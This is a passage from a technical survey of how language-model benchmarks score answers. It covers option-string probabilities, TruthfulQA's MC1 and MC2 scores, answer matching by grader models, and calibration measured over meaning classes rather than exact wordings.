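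None of these formulas adds up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings. The one that divides by the number of characters adjusts for length, but may over-correct. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, another 2026 conference paper, found that dividing by length often does this and so favours longer options. Its alternative uses an explicit prior over answer lengths and needs no further runs of the model.

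The formulas' names can also be ambiguous. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a blog post from the group behind lm-evaluation-harness, describes `acc_norm` as dividing by bytes, but the harness's documentation describes it as dividing by characters and lists the byte version separately. The two versions give the same result for plain English, but an accented letter takes two bytes, so they can rank options differently in other languages. EleutherAI avoids dividing by tokens because two models could give a text the same probability but get different scores if they split it into different numbers of tokens.

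lm-evaluation-harness also offers two measures that look only at the correct answer's string and ignore the wrong options. One is its log-probability. The other, bits per byte, is

bits per byte = −log₂ P(s | x) / (length of s in bytes)

where lower is better. These measures are fully exposed to surface-form competition, because a penalty for unusual wording cannot cancel out against a similar penalty on the wrong options. "Whirlpool bath" has 14 bytes, so with its probability of 0.03 it scores 0.36 bits per byte. If the model had put the whole class probability of 0.60 on that string, the score would have been 0.05. A developer who compares two models on such a measure may be comparing how closely their style matches the benchmark's.

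### Letters and written answers

Scoring letters avoids competition between synonyms, but most vocabularies have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space in front. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that some researchers treat the space as a separate token while others attach it to the letter. Guo and colleagues report that the paper found this choice can change accuracy by up to 11% and alter the ranking of models.

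A bigger concern for instruction-tuned models is whether the most probable letter matches the answer the model would write. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) used human readers as the standard for comparing letter scoring with two ways of extracting an answer from a written reply, pattern-matching rules and language models trained or prompted for the job. A model that can write freely may reason before settling on an answer, so its first-token probabilities can be a poor predictor of its final answer.

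Molfese and colleagues concluded that traditional scoring often underestimates models, and that language models used to extract answers make systematic errors of their own. They also describe a trade-off between strict format instructions, which make the answer easier to extract, and free-form writing, which gives the model more opportunity to reason. They did not test option-string scoring, so their results cannot show how much of the disagreement between methods comes from divided probability.

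Rules for extracting a model's answer can produce different answers from the same reply. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) gives an example from a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before its final answer. One rule returned an answer from the middle of the thinking, another returned an option's text instead of its label, and a third returned a "C" that was part of an option's text. Only one rule identified the final answer correctly.

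Some developers now use a language model to judge whether replies are correct. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) tested this approach on three other models' replies to questions from MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and GPQA. A human annotator checked 1,200 replies against the reference answers, and the paper compared those judgements with the results of pattern matching and of the language-model judge. It cites the comparison as evidence for using the language-model judge, even though every prompt had told the model to end with "the answer is X".

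## What truthfulness benchmarks miss when they score fixed wordings

A badly worded option can make a model look ignorant on an ordinary quiz, but on a truthfulness test it can make the model appear to favor a popular myth over the facts. The best-known truthfulness test is TruthfulQA.

### MC1 and MC2

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" In the main test, a model writes its own answers and people judge whether they are true. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Because human judging is expensive, the researchers added a version that uses lists of true and false reference answers. The tester scores each reference answer by option-string scoring, so the model does not see the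 lists.

This version has two scores, which Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, define in a paper on tuning models. MC1 compares one true reference with several false ones and gives a point if the true string is the most probable. MC2 uses several true references and gives partial credit:

MC2 = Σ P(true references) / Σ P(all references)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to a question's one true reference answer, and 0.03 and 0.01 to its two false ones. The model can get very different scores depending on which other true wordings the test lists.

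| True references | False references | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03, 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 / 0.06 = 0.33 |
| 0.02, 0.03 | 0.03, 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 / 0.09 = 0.56 |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.40 | 0.03, 0.01 | 0 | 0.45 / 0.49 = 0.92 |

MC1 stays at 0 because it uses only the first true reference. The true wording with a probability of 0.40 does not count toward the scores in the first two rows, although the model would produce it far more often than any listed string.

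MC2 does add up the probabilities of several wordings, but only of those on the list. Let T and F be the total probabilities of all true and all false answers, and let t and f be the fractions of those totals that fall on listed strings. Then

MC2 / (1 − MC2) = (T / F) × (t / f)

If the lists cover the same fraction of the true probability as of the false, t/f is 1 and the score is right even when both fractions are tiny. In the first row, if the table shows every answer the model might give, T/F is 0.45/0.04, or about 11. But the lists cover all of the false probability and only 4% of the true probability, so the odds fall to one half and MC2 to 0.33.

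### How the reference lists affect the score

Lin and colleagues took true answers from Wikipedia or another source and added common variations. For "Where is Walt Disney's body?" they listed one statement that the body was cremated and three that it was interred (in Forest Lawn Memorial Park, in Glendale, California, or in the U.S.). These differ in detail, so MC2 sums the probability of different true answers as well as different wordings. For the false answers, they also searched the internet for misconceptions and found claims that the body is frozen, in suspended animation or buried under Disneyland. A model's MC2 could only rise with each true answer they added and only fall with each false one.

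The researchers acknowledge that the lists cannot cover every answer a model might give. The lists do cover meanings well, since about 80% of the written answers the researchers checked closely matched a reference in meaning. A person can see that "He was cremated" matches a longer reference, but a score that sums the probabilities of exact strings gives it no credit.

The references also vary in length. Suppose the true reference with a probability of 0.02 included a qualification that the model would add only one time in a hundred. Its probability would fall to 0.0002, and MC2 in the first row would drop from 0.33 to 0.005.

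Correcting for answer length can nearly erase the differences between models' MC2 scores. *KALAHI* (Montalan, Ngui and colleagues, 2024) adapted MC1 and MC2 for a test of Filipino culture and divided each log-probability by the answer's length in bytes. Across nine models, MC1 ranged from 25% to 46%, but MC2 only from 50.1% to 50.7%. This is probably because the division shrinks the gaps between log-probabilities. Suppose a true and a false answer are each 80 bytes long and have log-probabilities of −60 and −64. The true one is about 55 times as probable, so MC2 is 0.98. Dividing by 80 gives −0.75 and −0.80, which correspond to 0.472 and 0.449, so MC2 falls to 0.51.

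A score compressed in this way mostly reflects the number of references. With three true and five false answers of nearly equal corrected probability, MC2 is about 0.38 however accurate the model is. Montalan and colleagues interpret a score above 0.5 as a preference for culturally relevant answers, which is safe only if the lists of true and false answers are equally long. The compressed scores may still rank models well. Montalan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.988 between MC1 and MC2. The nine pairs in their table give only 0.84, but removing Aya 23 raises it to 0.988. Aya 23's listed MC2 matches the next model's and may be a copying error.

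TruthfulQA's most famous result, that the largest models were generally the least truthful, is not explained by wording. The trend appeared both in multiple-choice scores and when people judged written answers, which can receive credit in any wording. GPT-3's share of true answers fell from 37.0% with 350 million parameters to 20.4% with 175 billion. A different scoring rule contributed to the fall. Lin and colleagues count "I have no comment" as true, along with empty replies such as "You smash a mirror", and small models gave more uninformative answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%.

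### Shortcuts in the options

Lin and colleagues computed MC1 from string probabilities, but *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that many testers now show the model all the options and ask it to choose one. Showing the options reduces competition between wordings, but it can also let the model find the answer by comparing them. Many reference answers are deliberate paraphrases of one another, which helps a grader recognize a written answer. If three options say in different words that coughing can stop a heart attack and a fourth says that it cannot, a model can pick the odd one out without any medical knowledge.

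Divided probability can make a model's score understate what it has learned, and shortcuts can make the score overstate it. Adding true paraphrases to a list may therefore improve MC2 but make a test that shows the model the options easier to pass without knowing the facts.

In January 2025 Evans and colleagues released a version with one true and one false option per question, matched where possible in format and length. Models' scores on it correlated very highly with their MC1 scores, and nearly all models did better on the new version. They took both results as signs that models had not relied much on the shortcut. The correlation is reasonable evidence for this, but the higher scores are not, because guessing gives 50% with two options and at most 20% with the five or six in MC1.

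The new version also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to choose between the two options without seeing the question, and it chose correctly on 83% of held-out questions. The true and false options must therefore still differ systematically. Chandak and colleagues note that a model taking the test in the usual way does not necessarily use these differences.

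A model tuned on TruthfulQA has more opportunity to learn the benchmark's wording. Yin and colleagues trained models to prefer the benchmark's true references to its false ones, then tested them on other questions. Gemma-7B's MC1 rose from 31.5% to 60.5% and its MC2 from 48.1% to 79.4%. The model may have become more truthful, or it may have learned how true answers are phrased in TruthfulQA. Either would raise the probability of the true references, so these scores cannot distinguish the two.

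The original scores remain in use. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a Stanford data page, gives question-by-question MC1 results for 150 models. In *No One Size Fits All*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) report that rewriting the questions raised GPT-4o's MC1 from 81.4% to 88.8%. They compare this with 32.2% and 54.2% for two methods that alter the workings of Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model. But they treated GPT-4o as a black box and graded its replies, while researchers usually test methods that alter a model's workings on string probabilities. The gap may therefore reflect the scoring procedure as well as the models. Format also had a large effect on GPT-4o's results, since without rewriting it scored about 81% on the multiple-choice questions and 49.6% on the open-ended ones.

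### Measures of knowledge that allow many wordings

Some researchers have built the variety of wordings into the definition of knowledge. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as William Shakespeare, occupation and playwright. Their score, KaRR, adds up the probabilities of the object's aliases, including "playwright" and "dramatist". It also averages over names for the subject ("Swan of Avon") and phrasings of the relation:

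KaRR = √[ P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) ]

Here P(o | s, r) is the probability of any alias of the object o, given the subject s and relation r. The first denominator is the object's average probability when the relation varies, and the second is its average when the subject varies. KaRR is therefore similar to PMI scoring, but it sums probabilities over aliases. Dong and colleagues collected about 1.4 million aliases, mostly from the public database Wikidata.

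KaRR scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement) with human ratings of what GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, knew about 410 facts. The correlation was 0.17 for a test that checked whether the model's top answer contained one fixed string. Averaging the probabilities from a sample of prompts, with the same aliases and phrasings as KaRR, gave 0.32. Allowing for many wordings therefore seems to help, but it does not explain all of KaRR's advantage.

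Dividing by a prior has the same drawback here as in PMI scoring. A fact counts as known if its KaRR exceeds 22, a threshold that Dong and colleagues chose to match human judgements of GPT2-XL. Suppose the object is "United States", with an average probability of 0.1 when the relation varies and 0.2 when the subject varies. Even if the model gives the right answer a probability of 1, KaRR is only 1/√0.02, or about 7, so the fact would not count as known.

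The best of the 20 models, OPT with 175 billion parameters, passed the threshold on 23% of facts. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA passed on 13.9%, but Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, passed on 8.2%. Dong and colleagues suggest that the tuning damaged the model's ability to produce correct facts reliably. Alpaca may instead begin its replies differently, which would lower the probability of every bare alias without any loss of knowledge.

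*Inside-Out*, which ranks each right answer against each wrong one, is a better test of how much divided probability matters. It compared several scores on about 1,700 questions for each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The scores included string probability; P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct; and the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize correct answers from the model's internal activity. The candidate answers came from 1,000 samples per question, plus the reference answer if the model had not produced it.

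One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are four of the six candidates, with scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate | Correct? | String probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BMW" | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| "Volvo" | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| "BMW Group" | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| "Volvo Buses" | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

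The six candidates form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. String probability ranked three of these pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings would not have helped here, because the two BMW answers together are more than 60 times as probable as the two Volvo answers.

Wording did affect scores on other questions. Under string probability, a model sometimes ranked all the correct answers it had sampled above every wrong one, which earned a perfect score. Adding the reference answer, a correct wording the model had never sampled, then reduced the score to zero on an all-or-nothing measure, because that wording ranked below a wrong answer.

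But the average gap of 40% between internal and token-based scores has another cause. *Inside-Out* measured this gap against the best token-based score, which was P(True) in every comparison. P(True) assesses each answer in a separate prompt, so the wordings do not compete for probability. In about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct in any wording. A probe can evidently detect information that even a complete sum over wordings would not capture.

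### Free answers graded by a matching model

Testers can avoid string probabilities by letting the model write an answer and checking its meaning. In answer matching, which Chandak and colleagues recommend, the model answers the question without being given options. A second model then receives the question, the reply and a reference answer, and checks whether the reply means the same as the reference.

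Chandak and colleagues first tested this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program about Qwen2.5-7B's answers, measured by Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Scoring method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Option-string scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice with options shown | 0.26 |
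| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 as grader, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as matcher | 0.98 |

Option-string scoring gives a model no chance to work through a problem before answering, which Chandak and colleagues suggest as a reason for its poor agreement (0.07). That figure does not measure surface-form competition.

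They also had people grade 800 written replies on each of two harder tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. But the people also graded against the reference answers, so this agreement does not show that the references were true. When Lin and colleagues asked an outsider to check 100 TruthfulQA questions, the outsider disagreed with their labels on 7%, though they attribute about half of these disagreements to the outsider's mistakes.

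The human comparison covered only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single correct answer. This filter removed more than half of the questions. Many TruthfulQA questions would fail it too. For example, the one about Disney's body has several true answers at different levels of detail. A grader for such questions needs a list of references, as in the open-ended test that Yin and colleagues describe, which gives GPT-4 examples of both true and false answers. Unlike MC2, this test does not require the model's answer to match any reference word for word.

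A grader's errors can still depend on wording. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to grade TruthfulQA answers, and it agreed with human judges on 90% to 96% of answers from most of the larger models. On the human participant's answers, it agreed with the judges 89.5% of the time. A grader that marked every answer true would have agreed more often, because 94% of those answers were true. Comparing the words in an answer with those in the reference answers did much worse, at 71.7%.

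The trained grader had particular trouble with long or qualified answers. It rejected the participant's correct explanation that Earth's gravity reaches the International Space Station even though astronauts there experience weightlessness. Errors like this can change a ranking. Suppose one model writes long answers, 90% of which are true, and the grader rejects 10% of the true ones. A second model writes shorter answers, 85% of which are true, and the grader rejects only 2% of the true ones. If the grader accepts no false answers, the first model scores 81% and the second 83%.

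Newer matchers may make fewer such errors. Chandak and colleagues found that model rankings stayed highly stable when they changed the matcher, and saw no sign that matchers favoured their own answers. They did not test whether a model could get a matcher to accept vague replies or several answers at once, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores as a check.

Even a perfect matcher grades only the answer that the model wrote. In TruthfulQA's main test, the model writes the most probable token at each step. As with the maximum in ParaEval, a false answer can therefore be chosen even when the true answers have a larger total probability, if that probability is split among wordings that begin differently. The matcher will correctly mark the false answer wrong, but only repeated sampling would show that the model gives true answers more often.

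## Calibration studies that count meanings instead of strings

Repeated sampling can also measure confidence, but early calibration studies used the probabilities of fixed strings. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, a 2021 paper by Jiang, Araki and colleagues, tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on multiple-choice questions and on questions whose answer was a phrase from a given passage. It measured a model's confidence in each candidate answer as the probability of that answer's string divided by the total for all the candidates.

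The study measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins of a reliability diagram, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A 3-billion-parameter T5, further trained on question answering, had an accuracy of 76.9% and a calibration error of 0.095 on one group of multiple-choice tests. On a much harder set, its accuracy was 43.7% and its error was 0.222. After the same training, BART and GPT-2 had errors of 0.166 and 0.243 on the first group. The models were often overconfident, and most of their confidence scores were close to 0 or 1.

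### Summing over back-translated answers

One remedy that Jiang and colleagues tried was to add up the probabilities of several wordings. A translation program turned each candidate into German and back, giving 100 English versions with many duplicates, and the researchers used the five most frequent distinct ones. They summed the probabilities of these versions and rescaled the totals as before. In a question about someone who had practised for months for a driving test, the right option "devoted" scored 0.04 and its paraphrase "dedicated" scored 0.94. (The scores listed for four wordings add up to 1.48, so they are not shares of one distribution.)

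The table compares this remedy with temperature scaling, which uses a single fitted value to make all the confidence scores less extreme. The multiple-choice results start from a version of T5 whose calibration had already improved through extra fine-tuning.

| Calibration error | Multiple choice | Harder multiple choice | Phrase from a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.114 |
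| Sum over paraphrases | 0.051 | 0.122 | 0.114 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.107 |

Summing over paraphrases helped on multiple-choice questions but not on the passage questions. With an 11-billion-parameter T5, it lowered the error on the harder set from 0.107 to 0.092 but made little difference on the easier tests (0.034 and 0.035).

These results show that unequal wording shares added some error, but they only weakly test how much divided probability lowers confidence. The multiple-choice prompts listed the options, so the model could copy their wording. The scores for each question also had to sum to one, so competition could favour one option over another but could not make them all look improbable. Jiang and colleagues left out free-form questions, where divided probability matters most, because they found it hard to judge whether a differently worded answer was correct.

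### Confidence as a share of samples

In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple measured calibration on free-form answers grouped by meaning. They put five solved examples in each prompt, sampled 50 answers per question and assigned each answer to a meaning class. They took the largest class as the model's answer and its share of the 50 samples as the semantic confidence.

The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions that were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts asked for a word or short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning before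 the answer. They ran more than 650 evaluations.

### Why training could calibrate meanings

Training a base model minimizes cross-entropy loss, the average of −log P over the text it has to predict, and does not explicitly target calibration about meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this training can still produce calibration because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple adjustment.

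Take all the questions on which a model gives its most probable meaning class the same probability c, and suppose that this class is correct for a fraction a of them. Now multiply the probability of every string in the class by the same factor, eᵗ, and rescale so that all strings again sum to one. The average loss on these questions changes by

change in loss = log(1 − c + c·eᵗ) − a·t

At t = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a. If the model is overconfident, c is larger than a, and a slightly negative t lowers the loss. If it is underconfident, a slightly positive t does. When c equals a, no adjustment of any size lowers the loss, because the curve is convex. For a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the best factor is about 0.64, which brings the confidence down to 60% and lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per question. The adjustment scales all wordings in the class equally,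 so their shares of the class stay the same.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, for any way of grouping strings, a model is perfectly calibrated about its most probable class if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with a factor that may depend on the confidence, lowers its loss.

The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that a trained model has already made any improvement it could easily learn. Earlier theoretical work supports a weaker version of this assumption. The explanation also assumes that the adjustment is easy to learn when a model can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each meaning. On this second point, Nakkiran and colleagues proved only that a small additional circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities if the model's confidence in its top class is available at every point in the answer. This shows that the adjustment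 is easy to represent, but not that a model would learn it in training.

The theory also requires the test questions to resemble the training data. The researchers therefore say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, would be consistent with their theory. A model that is well calibrated on trivia may still be poorly calibrated on questions that invite a popular falsehood.

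To test the link between prediction and calibration, the researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K to predict the distribution of each model's final answers directly from the question. The predictions were poor for step-by-step answers and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers, which were also the cases with large calibration errors. The add-ons never saw the correct answers, so the result supports the theory, although it covers only one family of models and one dataset.

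### Base models, tuned models and styles of answer

Only base models that answered without step-by-step reasoning were reliably well calibrated.

| Model | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Well calibrated | Well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

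Base models with 1 billion parameters or fewer were already well calibrated when they answered directly, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A weak model can be well calibrated if its confidence is low on the many questions it gets wrong.

A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models helps show which kind of training causes the overconfidence. The first was the base model Mistral-7B. The second was trained further on example responses, using the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The third had that same further training, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the responses that people or other models prefer. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Differences in architecture or pretraining data cannot explain this, since all three share a base model. This is only one set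 of models, but the result agrees with the theory, which predicts calibration only for training with a loss such as cross-entropy.

Base models that reason step by step are underconfident because their samples reach different answers, not because of wording. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a weak plurality of the samples. If the right number appears in 60% of the samples on every question, the model's accuracy is 100% and its confidence is 60%. The other 40% of samples contain different numbers, so grouping answers by meaning would not raise its confidence.

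### One-word answers and full sentences

The similar results for short and full-sentence answers are the study's strongest evidence that wording lowers string confidence without lowering the model's confidence in the meaning. The full-sentence prompts used examples with varied structures to encourage many phrasings. Suppose a model gives Paris a class probability of 0.80. When it answers in one word, the string "Paris" might have a probability of 0.75. When it answers in a sentence, the same 0.80 might be spread over hundreds of strings, with only 0.05 on the most probable one. If string probability were used as the measure of confidence, the model would appear 15 times less sure when asked for full sentences, even though its class probability for Paris had not changed.

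The missing probability could have gone to other cities or to other sentences that give Paris as the answer. In the first case, semantic confidence would have fallen, and the model would have been calibrated only if its accuracy had fallen equally far. In the second, grouping sentences by meaning should recover the missing probability, and confidence should still match accuracy. Base models stayed close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram in both styles, across four datasets and several model families, as the second explanation predicts. These results are averages over thousands of questions, so a model's confidence on any one question may still differ between the two styles.

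### Errors in the mapping

The result depends on the program that maps answers to classes. When replies were full sentences, Qwen3-14B, an instruction-tuned model, extracted a short answer from each. For trivia and factual questions, the same model then judged whether two short answers agreed, which put "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" in the same class. For mathematics, the researchers compared the extracted numbers or symbols directly. Full-sentence answers to mathematics questions were also well calibrated, so the finding does not rest entirely on a language model's judgement of which answers are equivalent.

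Mapping errors can raise or lower measured confidence. If the program splits 45 matching answers into groups of 25 and 20, measured confidence falls from 90% to 50%. If it merges different answers, measured confidence is too high. The extraction prompt for Qwen3 includes an instruction to keep only the most precise part of a location, with "Seattle, Washington" becoming "Seattle" as an example. Applied literally, that rule would turn both "Portland, Oregon" and "Portland, Maine" into "Portland".

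A model can be well calibrated even when the grouping is wrong, because the theorem holds for any grouping. If a program sorted answers only by continent, the model could still be well calibrated, but its confidence would be about the continent rather than the city. Researchers therefore have to check the groups separately.

SimpleQA measured calibration with a simpler grouping. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, it sampled several answers to each question, matched them as strings and took the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. String matching combines exact repetitions but can miss paraphrases. If 45 of 100 samples say "15 March 1921", 35 say "March 15, 1921" and 20 give another date, exact matching assigns 45% confidence to an answer that 80% of the samples give. Short answers reduce this problem, but dates and names can still take several forms.

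### Too few samples

Even when answers are grouped perfectly by meaning, the largest group's share of a small sample tends to be higher than the model's true confidence. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, its true confidence is 50%, but one answer will usually appear more often by chance, and the researcher records that larger share.

| Number of samples | Average measured confidence when the true value is 50% |
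|---|---|
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 56% |

The bias almost disappears when one answer clearly dominates. It makes models look overconfident, so it cannot explain why base models that reason step by step are underconfident. It is also unlikely to explain the difference between the Mistral models, since all three had 50 samples per question.

Studies with fewer samples are more exposed to this bias. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (April 2026), Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions. Calibration improved with more samples, though the gains began to level off after about 10. AUROC, which measures how well the confidence scores rank the answers, stayed largely the same.

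### Post-training and the variety of wordings

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chatbot, could change both how sure the model is of a meaning and how many ways it words that meaning. Suppose a base model and two tuned versions of it each answer 70% of a set of questions correctly.

| Model | Class probability | Wording share | String probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
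| Tuned, with some variety left | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Tuned, with one dominant wording | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The base model is calibrated about meanings, but its string probabilities make it look badly underconfident. In the last row, tuning has removed nearly all the splitting of probability among wordings, so the overconfidence caused by tuning shows up in the string probability. The middle row is the most misleading. Its string probability matches the accuracy exactly, but only because the model's overconfidence about the meaning is offset by the splitting among wordings. A developer who checked only string probabilities would conclude that this model was well calibrated.

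Nakkiran and colleagues found that tuned models remain overconfident after answers are grouped by meaning, so narrower wording would not fix the overconfidence. Their results cannot show whether post-training narrows the wording, because semantic confidence does not depend on how a class's probability is divided among its strings. A direct test would compare the wording term of string entropy, H(strings | classes), in a base model and its tuned version on the same questions.

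### Fitting a temperature

Lamb and colleagues tried to correct the overconfidence of tuned models with temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw token scores by a single number, the temperature τ, before the model turns them into probabilities. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, and values below 1 concentrate it. The researchers fitted τ on about 60,000 questions from each dataset, then tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 other questions. They drew 10 answers per question and grouped them with an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another.

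The paper calls the uncorrected models "base" models, but they are instruction-tuned, so its finding that they are poorly calibrated does not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues. The table gives the calibration error, with confidence measured as the share of samples in the largest class. SQuAD questions come with a passage that contains the answer, while the model must answer questions in the other two datasets from memory.

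| Dataset and model | τ = 1.0 | τ = 0.5 | Fitted τ | Value of fitted τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 | 1.26 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 | 1.80 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 1.18 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 | 2.00 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 | 2.41 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 | 1.70 |
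| SQuAD, Llama | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 1.38 |
| SQuAD, Qwen | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 1.75 |
| SQuAD, Mistral | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 1.09 |

On the two memory tests, fitting the temperature cut calibration error by more than half compared with τ = 1.0. The errors of 0.3 to 0.5 on Natural Questions are probably too large to come mainly from small samples. On SQuAD, where the models were right about 95% of the time and already well calibrated, fitting the temperature made calibration slightly worse.

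A temperature of 0.5 gave smaller errors than 1.0 on both memory tests. This is puzzling because every fitted temperature is above 1, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 should make an overconfident model worse. Lamb and colleagues do not explain the result. The difference between the fitted temperature and either fixed one is easier to interpret than the difference between 0.5 and 1.0.

The temperature acts on each token before the answers are sampled or grouped, so it can change which questions rank as more certain, which a monotone correction of the final score cannot do. For Qwen on SQuAD, the AUROC of the largest class's share rose from 0.534 at τ = 1.0 to 0.726 at the fitted temperature, although calibration did not improve.

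More flexible corrections did less well than a single temperature. For Llama on Natural Questions, a single temperature left an error of 0.057, compared with 0.149 for a method that sets a new temperature at each position in the text and 0.168 for a form of Platt scaling with separate parameters for every token in the vocabulary. Lamb and colleagues argue that the position-by-position method fits common filler words, which have little effect on an answer's meaning. As evidence, they report that its training loss often fell almost to zero, but it still did poorly when they counted meanings.

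Using a single temperature does not entirely avoid this problem. The researchers fitted it to the exact tokens of the reference answers, so a model was also penalized for preferring a different but correct wording. The fitted value may therefore be partly a correction for style.

### The audit of the groups

Lamb and colleagues checked the grouping on 100 Natural Questions items, with 10 Llama answers to each. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 judged whether every group contained only equivalent answers and whether different groups had different meanings. The researchers then reviewed its judgements by hand and estimated that the grouping was 94% accurate.

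In most of the errors, the entailment model had put differently worded admissions of not knowing the answer into separate groups. Such errors lower measured confidence when a model mostly declines to answer, but have little effect on questions it does answer. If the 94% refers to questions, a sample of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 88% to 97%. The reviewers also saw Claude's verdicts before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. The audit covers short answers from one model on one dataset, and entailment models make other errors on longer or more varied text.

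The researchers' marking method could also have affected the calibration figures. They drew up to four answers from the largest group and counted the model as right if any of them matched the reference. If a group wrongly combined a right answer with a wrong one, this rule would often give the model credit, which raises accuracy and makes overconfidence look smaller. They marked matches mainly by comparing words, which agreed with marking by the entailment model 91% of the time on TriviaQA.

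### From phrases to the state of a patient or a market

A calibrated class probability matches how often a model is right on average, but professionals usually want the probability of a diagnosis or a market condition given particular evidence. Dixon (July 2026) treats the model's language as a measuring instrument that must be calibrated against such probabilities. In the earlier clinical example, the two phrases for an urgent case together had a probability of 0.60 under both versions of the prompt.

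Dixon's procedure continues from that total. Before looking at the test data, the researcher fixes which phrases express which state and puts any other reply in a separate category. If those other replies have a probability of 0.05, dividing by the remaining 0.95 raises the urgent state from 0.60 to 0.63. The researcher then uses a separate set of cases to fit a map from these rescaled probabilities to reference probabilities. The map is linear in the logarithms of the ratios between the states' probabilities, plus a constant. This step gave the 0.51 in the earlier example.

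Rescaling can magnify measurement errors when few replies fit any state. Dixon proved that if errors in grouping and scoring add up to e, and the listed states have a total probability of at least m, with e smaller than m, then the rescaled probabilities can be wrong by at most 2e/m, summed over the states. With e = 0.03, the limit is 0.075 when m = 0.80 and 0.30 when m = 0.20. A tester who drops most of a model's replies and rescales the rest can therefore get a confident-looking result from unreliable measurements.

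The map also works only if different medical situations produce different language. If a model uses nearly the same phrase probabilities for a patient with a 55% chance of being urgent and one with a 95% chance, no later calibration can distinguish them. If situations one unit apart in log-ratio terms always produce language at least half a unit apart, and the measurement error is at most 0.05, the recovered value can be wrong by at most 0.20.

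Dixon tested the procedure on professional text about financial markets and on simulated cases with exactly known probabilities. The simulations used 520 scenarios, each measured five times with each of two small OpenAI models. For each model, Dixon used 240 scenarios to fit the map and held out 100 for the final test. On the market text, probabilities derived from phrases agreed with the reference better than the numerical confidence the same model stated. In the simulations, the procedure recovered the known probabilities on new cases, and its error ranges were valid. The estimates changed little when Dixon paraphrased the prompt and moved when the evidence changed, but they also depended on the order of the evidence in the prompt.

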